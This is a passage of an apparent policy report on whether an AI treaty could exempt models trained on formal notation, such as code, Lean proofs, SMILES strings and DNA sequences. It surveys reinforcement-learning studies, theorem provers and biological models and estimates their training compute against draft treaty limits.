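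Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved fewer problems than the originals, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved from 34.0% to 51.0%.

They also used a language model to sort solutions by strategy, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had never used on that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

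These strategies may not have been new to the model. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, there is a 44% chance that a sample of 16 answers won't include it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, changing how often it uses each one can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts, so the improvement on BoxNet could have happened without new strategies.

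Judging by the published studies, most of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining. The evidence is weaker for very long training runs, which few of these studies attempted. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could give a model abilities it lacked after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can make a system more dangerous even if it only draws out abilities the model already has. If one failed step ruins a 20-step task, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the task about 1% of the time. Improving the model to 98% per step, without teaching it any new kind of step, raises that to about 67%. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no checker to pick the one good answer out of 256, so an ability that appears that rarely is of little use until training makes it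 reliable.

### A general model with formal training data

A laboratory could get past a data test that ignores pretraining by training an old chatbot further only on molecules, or by repeating the *Absolute Zero* training on it. For the *Absolute Zero* run, the laboratory would have to show an inspector only one trivial Python function, the software that runs and scores the programs, and some English instructions to the model. The run would pass easily if the test tolerated a little English, and the result would be a general chatbot that was better at programming and mathematics than before.

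The draft treaty's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training wouldn't necessarily stop this. In *SWE-RL*, the model made 819,200 attempts of at most about 16,000 tokens each, including the problem. Assuming about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, two to generate the text and six to train on it, the run took less than 10²² FLOP. A developer could use more than ten times as much compute and stay within the limit. An exemption for formal data would remove the limit for even larger runs, which are the most likely to produce something new.

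An inspector could also count the model's own attempts as training data. In most of these runs, the attempts would contain a lot of English, so the runs would not qualify for the exemption. But the attempts don't exist when the laboratory applies, and a developer might reward the model for reasoning in code instead. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments inside the programs, so even a file that looks like code could contain English reasoning.

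A test that also covers the pretraining data would deny the chatbot the exemption. Whether that test is enough depends on whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities, which is disputed. If it mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, a model trained only on formal notation should know little about people, although it may be quite skilled at formal reasoning. If very long reinforcement learning can create new abilities, a model could pass the data test at every stage and still become a general problem-solver.

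None of these experiments started from a model without human language, so they can't rule that out. Through reinforcement learning, AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with no skill at board games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Programming is a far broader domain than Go, and a model that sets its own problems doesn't run out of them. It has to solve a few at the start, or every reward is zero, but a model pretrained only on code could probably predict what a short program prints.

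## What proof-writing systems learn from, and whether it carries over

Theorem proving is the field where researchers have come closest to building a capable system without human language. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof without human help, and mathematics requires few facts about people. If a model trained only on formal notation can do well at any difficult task, it should do well at proving theorems.

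### How Lean checks a proof

If two claims P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A mathematician could prove this in Lean as follows:

```lean
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line states the theorem. `P Q : Prop` introduces the two claims, `∧` means "and", and `h` names the assumption that P and Q both hold. The goal, `Q ∧ P`, comes just before `:=`. The word `by` starts a series of tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler ones or prove it directly.

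The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P. Lean then displays the assumption and the first of the new goals:

```
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q
```

The right half of `h` is Q, so `exact h.right` finishes this goal, and `exact h.left` finishes the other. Swapping the last two lines would cause an error, because `h.left` proves P, not Q.

Tactics are a convenient way to assemble a proof term, which encodes the whole argument and is checked by a part of Lean called the kernel (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Here the term is the pair `⟨h.right, h.left⟩`. A model can guess at tactics carelessly because the kernel will reject any proof that doesn't work.

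Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem matches what its author intended. If a mathematician meant to assume "P or Q" but typed "P and Q", Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### A prover that learned no English

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that solves plane geometry problems using a symbolic engine and a language model. The symbolic engine is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to the given facts until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out first, the language model suggests extra points.

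For example, suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, then have sides of the same lengths, so their angles match and the engine can finish the proof.

To make training data, the researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the engine on them. They traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that the conclusion didn't mention, the proof became an example of how to add a helpful point. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved extra points. The researchers then trained the language model from scratch on these proofs. It had 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens.

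AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The engine solved 14 alone, 15 when GPT-4 suggested the extra points, and 18 with rules of thumb written by people. So a small model trained without any English helped the engine much more than a large general model of the time did.

People still wrote the engine's rules, chose the kinds of construction the generator could use, and translated the test problems. The system's notation can express only 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems and nothing from other branches of mathematics. Trinh and colleagues think the method could extend to other subjects, but each would need its own generator and engine, and they expect this to be hard in fields such as combinatorics.

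AlphaGeometry is an excellent example of the narrow systems that a data test is meant to exempt, but it wouldn't have needed the exemption. Its published settings imply that training used at most about 5×10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a report.

### How much human text adds

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured what a prover gains from reading human text first. Their system, GPT-f, writes proofs in Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step substitutes terms into an earlier theorem. They trained some models only on Metamath proofs and others on 260 billion tokens of web text beforehand. Some of the latter also read another 16 billion tokens, either of code or of a mixture of code, mathematics papers and questions from a mathematics website. The figures are the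 percentages of about 1,000 unseen theorems that each model proved:

| Training before Metamath | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96 | 31.58 |
| Web text | 32.34 | 39.61 |
| Web text, then code | 33.61 | 41.55 |
| Web text, then code and mathematics | 34.79 | 42.56 |

The full mixture added 5.8 points for the smaller model and 11.0 for the larger one. Most of the larger model's gain came from ordinary web text, very little of which could have been about formal proofs. Without any text, making the model more than four times as large added only 2.6 points. The advantage of mathematics over code alone is about ten theorems in a thousand and could be due to chance.

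Polu and Sutskever think that the models learned features from text that are useful for formal reasoning. That may be right, but the pretrained models also had far more training in total. The later experiments with brackets and grids suggest that training on symbols first might have provided part of the same benefit, but this comparison didn't include a model trained that way.

A prover can also improve by training on proofs it has found. Two rounds of this training, which also taught the model to predict which goals it could probably prove, raised the larger model's score from 42.56% to 47.21%. The two rounds added no new human text, although the model had already been trained on a lot of it.

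AlphaProof, the Lean prover that Hubert and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, depends on human text at more stages. Its 3-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people wrote for mathlib. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning on about 80 million Lean problems, which a language model translated from about a million problems in ordinary mathematical prose.

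At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a general chatbot model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then spent two to three days on each proof.

The practice stage took about 80,000 chip-days. Even at a tenth of the chips' rated speed, that would be roughly 6×10²³ FLOP, six times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. Almost everything the model handled at this stage was Lean, so the run might qualify for an exemption for formal data if the data test ignored the earlier text.

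Leanabell-Prover and NanoProof are smaller efforts. For *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from two existing 7-billion-parameter provers, both trained on proofs with English explanations. They collected about 1.52 million formal statements, including 220,000 with verified proofs and detailed informal comments. At least 980,000 of the statements, nearly two-thirds, were translated from natural-language problems.

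Kripner and Straka (2026) trained the model in *NanoProof* from scratch, meaning that they didn't start from someone else's model. It isn't a formal-only system, because they first trained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They then trained it on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib, followed by reinforcement learning on 96,967 automatically translated problems. They left out an additional stage of 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub because it didn't improve the results.

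During reinforcement learning, NanoProof renames assumptions at random and shuffles their order, so it can't rely on helpful names. It still has to learn the English-like names of mathlib's theorems, because its tactics use those names.

| System | Human language in training | Formal data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None | 100 million generated proofs | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems |
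| GPT-f | Web text and mathematics | About 38,000 Metamath proofs | 56.2% of unseen Metamath theorems |
| AlphaProof | Mathematical text | Mathlib and 80 million translated problems | 99.6% of miniF2F |
| Leanabell-Prover | A pretrained language model and informal comments | 1.52 million statements, some with proofs | 59.8% of miniF2F |
| NanoProof | Mathematical web text | Mathlib and 97,000 translated problems | 50.8% of miniF2F |

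MiniF2F is a standard set of competition and undergraduate problems. The last three scores aren't strictly comparable, since AlphaProof used a corrected version of the set and an enormous amount of computation per problem. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation. Because the systems behind these scores differ in many other ways, the Metamath experiments are better evidence of what text adds.

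### Why provers plan in English

AlphaProof and NanoProof propose one tactic at a time and receive Lean's response before proposing the next. Leanabell-Prover writes the whole proof in one go. This takes less compute than a long search, but the model must track the remaining goals itself and gets no feedback on mistakes until the proof is finished.

Many provers of this second kind reason in English before they write any Lean. To prove that n(n + 1) is always even, for example, a model might first write that one of two consecutive numbers must be even, so their product is too. It can then use this argument as an outline for writing the proof in tactics.

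The approach also lets the prover use what it learned from informal mathematics, which is far more plentiful than mathematics written in Lean. In a 2025 comparison given by Zhang and colleagues, one general model could solve all of miniF2F in natural language, while a specialised prover from the same company solved only 50% in Lean. They suspected that some Lean proofs failed because of mistakes in the English explanation, so they had one language model correct the explanations and another describe how to turn a failed proof into a valid one.

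The finished models scored 6.6 and 2.2 percentage points higher than the earlier provers used for comparison. But their training also added more proofs and reinforcement learning, so these gains can't be credited to the English reasoning. Measuring its effect would require running the same prover on the same problems with and without a plan.

An English plan can also suggest the wrong approach. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives the example of school number theory problems in which a variable has only a few possible values. A person would usually look for a clever property of the numbers, but checking every value is often easier in Lean. For these problems, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the human proof.

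### Autoformalisation

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language such as Lean. According to *LeanSide* (2026), most recent work translates only the statement of a theorem and leaves another system to find the proof, while a smaller group of projects translates whole proofs. For the sentence "The sum of two odd numbers is even", a good translation would be:

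```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

`ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

A translation can be valid Lean and still be wrong. Suppose the translator added the assumptions that m is less than n and that n is less than m. No numbers satisfy both, so any statement follows from them, and Lean would accept a proof that establishes nothing about odd numbers. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, call the mismatch between the original statement and its translation the autoformalisation gap. Their system uses a second language model to compare each Lean statement with the original and reject it if, for example, a condition is missing or a number has changed. The second model can make mistakes, so this check doesn't guarantee that a translation is correct.

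Research mathematics is harder to translate because each project defines its own concepts. Khaitan and Ortega (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, trained a model on 3,431 tasks from existing Lean projects and tested it on projects it hadn't seen. Its share of complete proofs rose from 11% to 20%, and the share of its statements that matched the project's own version rose from 30% to 39%.

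Accurate translation matters less if the only purpose is to train a prover. Hubert and colleagues point out that AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem by proving or disproving it. This suggests that the human originals are useful mainly as a source of varied and interesting problems. A good enough generator might replace them, as one did in geometry.

Until then, most large Lean datasets will derive from human text, because people wrote the original problems and the model that translated them learned from human writing. As with synthetic Python problems, an inspector couldn't tell this from the files alone.

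These datasets probably teach a model very little about people. Translation removes most of the human setting, so a word problem about two trains becomes a pair of equations. If the exemption is meant to keep out knowledge of what people want and how to persuade them, translated Lean is fairly harmless. But a rule against any data derived from human language would exclude it, along with the practice data for AlphaProof and NanoProof and most of Leanabell-Prover's statements.

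### Does training on Lean carry over?

Treaty drafters also need to know whether training on Lean makes a model better at anything else. A clean experiment would train one copy of a model on Lean and another on an equal amount of different data, then give both the same mathematics exam in English. No such experiment appears to have been published, so this report has no figures for Lean comparable to those for code.

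Developers often train models on both formal and informal mathematics, which makes the effect of the formal proofs hard to isolate. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a Lean model on natural-language problem solving and four tasks that involve Lean. *Chain-of-Reasoning* (2025) includes instructions for turning Lean proofs back into informal ones. If a model trained on such translations improved at ordinary mathematics, the cause could be the new English text as much as the Lean.

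Some evidence suggests that skill in one style of Lean problem doesn't carry over well even to another. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) compared general models with models specialized for Lean on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, a set in which each theorem depends on newly introduced definitions and lemmas. The specialized models did reasonably well on miniF2F. On miniCTX, with 32 independent attempts per problem, they scored more than 20 percentage points below the weakest general model. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialized models had adapted too closely to problems without context.

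The two worst specialists were at a disadvantage because a setting meant to vary their answers apparently didn't work and their extra attempts added nothing. Some of the general models are also much larger. So the result gives reason to doubt that training on Lean automatically produces flexible mathematical ability, but it doesn't rule out transfer from a larger or more varied dataset.

Lean can help a general model while it works on a problem. In the system built by Leang and colleagues, one model solves a problem in English, others translate the answer into Lean and try to prove it, and the error messages show where to try again. On 93 competition problems, this raised the average scores of the models that reasoned in English by 8.6 to 25.8 percentage points. Some of that gain presumably comes from having several attempts, although on difficult problems feedback from Lean worked better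 than independent retries. No model received further training, so these gains are not evidence of what a model would learn from Lean files.

Some transfer from training still seems likely, because Lean resembles both program code and the symbolic derivations that helped a small model learn English tasks. Lean is also a programming language, and its developers wrote much of its theorem prover in Lean itself. An exemption for "Lean data" could therefore cover ordinary software as well as mathematics, unless the clause specified only theorems and proofs.

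### What a formal-only prover would lose

By late 2026, general models were doing much of the work that once needed specialised ones. In June, a comparison by Klingner and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of the miniF2F sample and Claude Opus 4.7 proved 86% of the miniCTX sample, both with up to 32 rounds of feedback from Lean. In September, Leang and colleagues replaced their specialised translator and prover with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, and the system still solved every competition problem. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO when it used the specialised translator and prover, with a 7-billion-parameter model doing the English reasoning.

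A prover restricted to formal data would lose the benefit of training on text first, which was worth up to 11 points in Metamath. The loss for a modern system is unknown, since far more practice with Lean might make up some of the difference. The prover also couldn't use English plans or, under a strict rule, translated problems. That would leave generated statements and what people have written directly in Lean.

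It would also be less convenient to use. A mathematician would have to state a question in Lean, as the experts did for AlphaProof, instead of typing it in English. The prover also couldn't explain its answer, which matters because machine-made proofs can be very long. Gu and colleagues cite a Lean proof of one 2025 IMO problem that runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the informal version. Their own system shortens proofs on miniF2F by 87% on average, using Lean to confirm that each shorter version is still valid. A formal-only developer could borrow part of that method, but users would still have to read the shorter proofs in Lean.

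For some purposes, none of this is a serious loss. A company that wants to verify a chip design already has the claim in formal notation and needs only a proof that the checker accepts. A mathematician exploring a new problem would probably prefer a general model, but a halt to new training wouldn't by itself remove the general models that already write Lean.

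## What models learn from SMILES and FASTA strings

AlphaGeometry was small enough that its developers wouldn't have needed an exemption. Developers of the largest protein and DNA models might have needed one, because those models took about as much computation to train as some chatbots, although their training data contained almost no human language. Chemists also train models on SMILES strings, so far on a much smaller scale.

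### How SMILES writes a molecule

Acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, has already shown how SMILES writes atoms, double bonds and branches. Rings need one more device. The writer cuts one bond of the ring, writes the atoms out as a chain, and puts the same digit after the two atoms that the bond joined. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, becomes:

```
c1ccccc1
```

The lower-case letters show that the ring is aromatic, which means roughly that its atoms share some of their electrons around the whole ring. Aspirin combines the two molecules:

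```
CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O
```

The string starts like acetic acid. The oxygen before the ring is bonded to the ring's first carbon, and an acid group, `C(=O)O`, is bonded to the last. Both carbons are marked 1, so they are neighbours, which puts the two side groups next to each other.

Software produces a SMILES string by starting at one atom and following the bonds (Ross, Belgodere and colleagues, 2021, *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties*). Starting at a different atom can give a different string, so ethanol can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`. Developers usually convert each molecule's string to one standard form before training.

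A parser, which turns a string back into a molecule, can reject the string for two kinds of error, which *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library* (2023) calls syntactic and semantic. `c1ccccc` has a syntactic error because nothing closes the ring. `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` follows the grammar but has a semantic error, because it gives the first carbon five bonds and carbon normally forms only four. Most strings of SMILES characters contain one error or the other, so an inspector could use a parser to find stray English in a chemical dataset. The parser would miss a few words, such as `ICON`, which is a valid chain of iodine, carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

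Invalid strings are a nuisance for chemists who want a model to invent molecules, because much of its output may be useless. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced a notation in which every string of symbols is a valid molecule, even a random one. Acetic acid looks like this:

```
[C][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]
```

The third symbol starts a branch. The `[C]` after it gives the length of the branch (here, one symbol) rather than adding a carbon atom, so the branch needs no closing bracket. The decoder also tracks how many bonds each atom has left. If a string puts a double bond after fluorine, which can form only one bond, the decoder uses a single bond instead.

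*SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) compares SELFIES to a very simple programming language, in which each string is a program that builds a molecule. A developer could use that comparison to argue that an exemption for programming languages covers SELFIES but not SMILES, even though both describe the same molecules. A clause that named chemical notations would avoid the argument.

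Chemists also use systematic names, which follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Aspirin's is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. "Benzoic acid" is the ring with its acid group, "acetyloxy" is the part that resembles acetic acid, and the 2 means that this part is attached to the carbon next to the one carrying the acid group. Software can convert such a name into a SMILES string and back.

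### What the letters in FASTA record

People designed the FASTA format, but the patterns in natural protein and genome sequences come from evolution, not human choice.

Cells read the DNA of a gene in groups of three letters, and each group stands for an amino acid or a stop signal. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for glycine, so a mutation in the third letter does not change the amino acid. The same is true of many other groups, so natural selection removes fewer changes in the third letter than in the first two. A model can learn this pattern by predicting letters in DNA sequences, without training on any biology textbook.

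Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, write that genomic sequences can be viewed as a form of natural language that evolved through nature. This metaphor could cause trouble in a treaty that left "natural language" undefined. Genomic sequences don't meet the ISO definition, because no community of people has ever used them as a language.

People still leave some traces in the data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that training on raw genomes of plants, animals and similar organisms worked poorly, so the researchers concentrated on stretches near known genes. Early in training they also used lower-case letters to mark repetitive DNA. Both choices reflect what biologists know, but a model could learn little from them about how people think or what persuades them.

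FASTA's rules are too loose to stop someone determined to cheat. There are 256 possible four-letter DNA sequences, enough to give every character of English text its own sequence. A developer could encode a novel this way, and a parser would accept every line as DNA. An inspector who compared the sequences with public databases would probably notice.

### Three models and their training runs

MoLFormer, which Ross and colleagues built at IBM, learned from 1.1 billion SMILES strings. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens in each string, hid most of them, and trained the model to restore the originals. Training took 208 hours on 16 Nvidia V100 chips, which is at most about 1.5×10²¹ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full rated speed throughout.

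Ross and colleagues then fine-tuned MoLFormer on measured properties of molecules. It outperformed every other model tested on three of six classification tests, including whether a substance passes from the blood into the brain, and came second on the others. It also seems to have learned something about molecular shape from the strings. Its attention patterns resembled the map of distances between atoms, although the resemblance was weak for atoms far apart. Models that received the atoms' three-dimensional positions still predicted molecular energies with errors about eight to ten times smaller than MoLFormer's.

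Training on more strings didn't always help. A version trained on all of ZINC, the larger of the two databases, did worse than one trained on a tenth of each, possibly because ZINC's molecules are shorter and less varied.

MoLFormer is a very narrow model. It turns a molecule into a list of numbers, and a small added network uses those numbers to predict one property at a time. The protein and DNA models are much larger and can generate new sequences.

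ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and learned from 2.78 billion proteins. According to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), its developers used it to generate a new green fluorescent protein, a relative of the one that makes some jellyfish glow. Evo 2, by Brixi and colleagues, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life.

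| Model | Training data | FLOP | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer | SMILES | At most 1.5×10²¹ | Free of any report |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | About 9×10²² | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07×10²⁴ | Illegal without a carveout |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25×10²⁴ | Illegal without a carveout |

ESM3 took 7% more computation than the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger Evo 2 took more than twice the ceiling. Anyone who wanted to train a successor to ESM3 or Evo 2 of the same size would need an exemption. DeepSeek-V3 took only about one and a half times as much computation as Evo 2.

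ESM3 is close enough to the compute limit that the way its training tokens are counted matters. Its 98 billion parameters and published figure of 771 billion unique tokens give about 4.5×10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which would be legal with approval. But the model presumably trained on many of those tokens more than once, so the actual total is probably higher. An inspector would have to ask for the number of tokens processed.

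To judge a mutation, Brixi and colleagues compare two probabilities from Evo 2:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutation makes the sequence look unlike those that have survived evolution, so the mutation is probably harmful. Although the training data had no labels for harmful mutations, the scores agreed fairly well with laboratory measurements on many proteins and helped identify harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

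Evo 2 can also write DNA. When the researchers used it to generate versions of a small bacterial genome, nearly 70% of the genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the previous Evo model. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* objects that many such tests may measure recall, since the model has seen a huge number of related genomes, and adds that nobody had yet tested a genome written by Evo 2 in a living cell. This is a reasonable criticism of the claims about design, but it applies less to the mutation scores, which the researchers compared with experiments.

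### Picking up a rule from examples

If a user shows a chatbot a few examples of a task, it can often handle a new case correctly without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. It gives language models much of their flexibility, and some have attributed it to special properties of human language.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 can do it too. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing the string or flipping every bit. They then replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters and used a third to separate the examples. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, a prompt for the rule that flips every bit could begin:

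```
AACACCAACCACAACCG
```

The first eight letters are an input, the next eight are the output, and G marks the end of the example. The model saw between 1 and 128 such examples, then received a new input and had to write the output. For comparison, the researchers gave Qwen3, a family of language models, the same problems with digits in place of DNA letters.

With 128 examples, both the 7-billion- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model tested got nearly 35%. Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. Both model families eventually beat the baseline of guessing the most common output in the prompt, which didn't improve with more examples.

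The model could solve some of these problems by working out which bits matter and then copying the answer from an example. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so 128 examples cover half of them. If a rule depends on just four of the bits, about eight of the examples will match the new input on those four and show the correct output. But flipping every bit depends on all eight, and the largest Evo 2 model still got five out of eight attempts right, too many to be luck when a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

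The comparison with Qwen3 is less informative because Qwen3's training data contain few long strings of the same two digits, whereas Evo 2's consist almost entirely of long strings of a few letters. The largest Qwen3 model copied its input correctly in only one attempt out of eight, yet Qwen3 does this easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its scores also rose sharply when the researchers used 0s and 1s, probably because its training data included such exercises. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that Evo 2 has the ability, but don't claim that it is better at it than a language model.

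The result weakens one argument for a data test, because a model can learn to pick up new rules while in use without training on human language. The 7-billion-parameter version did about as well as the larger one and used less than a tenth of the computation ceiling. But the rules were very simple, and the experiment didn't require multi-step planning or any knowledge of people.

The experiment didn't test reasoning in English, which Evo 2 never learned to read. In 2020, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee pretrained models on non-human datasets, including amino-acid sequences, and then tested them on English, but the results across those datasets were mixed. That isn't enough to claim that skill with proteins or genomes carries over to reasoning in language. A better test would train Evo 2 further on English and compare it with a model of the same design trained from scratch. The results with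 brackets and grids make it plausible that Evo 2 would have a modest head start.

### Models that join notation to English

There is better evidence that English helps with chemistry. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) built ether0 from a general language model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems, such as changing a molecule to make it dissolve better. It reads the question and reasons in English, then answers in SMILES.

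One task was to predict the product of a chemical reaction. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 got 70% right. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model not trained on English, got 64.1% on the same questions after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. When the researchers retrained Molecular Transformer on their own set of about 60,000, its accuracy never exceeded 30%. The comparison was uneven because ether0 is far larger and may have been trained on a good deal of chemistry text before its chemistry training began. But a developer restricted to formal notation would give up that advantage.

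As a side effect of the training, ether0 lost its ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. A capability test might therefore class it as narrow, while a data test that covered pretraining would class it as general. The data test seems more accurate, because the model still writes paragraphs of English reasoning, and further training could probably restore some of what it lost.

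Other developers mix the two kinds of data from the start. *Galactica* (2022) describes an early model whose training data combined scientific papers and textbooks with protein sequences and chemical formulas. NatureLM, which Microsoft researchers present in *Nature Language Model* (2025), was trained on a much larger share of notation. Of its 143 billion training tokens, about 81% are proteins, DNA, RNA, molecules or materials, 10% are text, and 9% combine two kinds of data. The researchers created part of that last group by inserting SMILES strings or protein sequences into scientific papers wherever the text named a molecule or protein.

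A rule that exempted models trained "mainly" on formal notation would cover NatureLM if only the 143 billion tokens from this stage of training counted. Yet a user can ask NatureLM in ordinary English for a molecule with certain properties. The researchers built it from existing language models, so it probably learned most of its English before this stage. They acknowledge that its language skills lag behind those of the leading models.

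ESM3 falls between these systems and a pure sequence model. Its training data included sequences, three-dimensional structures, and keywords for what a protein does. The keywords derive from descriptions that biologists wrote for protein databases. A user can supply keywords and, at least in principle, get a protein with a matching function. Evo 2's training data had less annotation of this kind, in the form of tags, added in the later stages of training, that give an organism's place in the tree of life. The tag for the bacterium *E. coli* is 126 characters long, and in bacterial genomes a tag appears about every 131,000 letters, so tags make up roughly 0.1% of that data.

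| Model | Human language in training | What a user supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer | None | A SMILES string | Numbers that describe the molecule |
| Evo 2 | Names of organisms | DNA, with or without a name | DNA, or the probability of a sequence |
| ESM3 | Function keywords | Part of a protein, keywords or both | A protein |
| NatureLM | An existing language model, plus scientific text | Instructions in English | Molecules, sequences or text |
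| ether0 | An existing language model, plus English reasoning | A chemistry question in English | English reasoning and a SMILES string |

The most sensible place to draw the line for an exemption is probably between ESM3 and NatureLM. The keywords in ESM3's training data and the species names in Evo 2's are only labels. A keyword can mark a protein as an enzyme, but a model can't learn from labels how to make an argument or describe what a person wants. It could learn both from sentences, which NatureLM's training data includes. A strict rule against any human language would still exclude ESM3 and Evo 2 from the exemption.

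An exemption that allows labels would still need to limit them, because the databases that hold keywords also hold paragraphs about each protein, and NatureLM's developers used such descriptions as training text. Without a limit, a developer could start with keywords and add longer and longer phrases until the labels were prose.

Some researchers have scientific reasons to avoid English anyway. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) criticises NatureLM for using natural language to connect different notations, partly because biological and chemical data are so scarce compared with text. According to *TheBioCollection* (2026), a newer model called LOGOS represents molecules, proteins, materials and their interactions in space with a shared scientific grammar. If this approach works well, a developer could build a model that covers much of chemistry and biology with little or no ordinary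 prose. Such a model would have broad scientific uses but would still be narrow in the sense that matters for a moratorium on general AI.

### Narrow models that are still dangerous

Biological models can be dangerous without being general. A model that helps scientists design useful proteins or drugs might also help someone design harmful ones, even if it has learned nothing about people. Ross and colleagues raise this concern even about chemical models as small as theirs, and warn that people could misuse systems that predict toxicity.

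Because of the risk, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues report that the model was then poor at predicting such sequences, and that its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. When testers tried to make it write such proteins, the output was effectively random.

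This is also evidence about data tests. A very large model trained on related material didn't learn the excluded subject by itself. But Brixi and colleagues caution that later training on a specific task might get around the safeguard, and they released the model's parameters for anyone to download. This is one more reason for a data test to cover a model's whole training history.

A data test for human language does not reduce this danger. It might even increase it, because the test most readily exempts models trained on molecules and genomes, and officials might treat the exemption as a sign that a model is safe. US policy has at times been stricter with models trained mainly on biological sequences, setting a lower reporting threshold for them. A treaty against superintelligence could leave biological risks to other laws, but the exemption should then specify that those laws still apply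 to an exempt run.

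## How existing laws classify code and sequence data

Lawmakers and judges have classified code, and sometimes biological sequences, but never to decide which models an AI treaty should exempt. Lawmakers needed a category for computer programs in copyright law, US courts had to decide whether publishing a program counts as speech, and AI regulators wanted to identify which models to monitor. These classifications differ because the laws have different purposes, so a drafter who borrows one should check its original purpose.

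### Copyright law

The TRIPS Agreement of 1994 sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article 10(1) requires them to protect computer programs "as literary works", whether in source code, which programmers write, or object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs.

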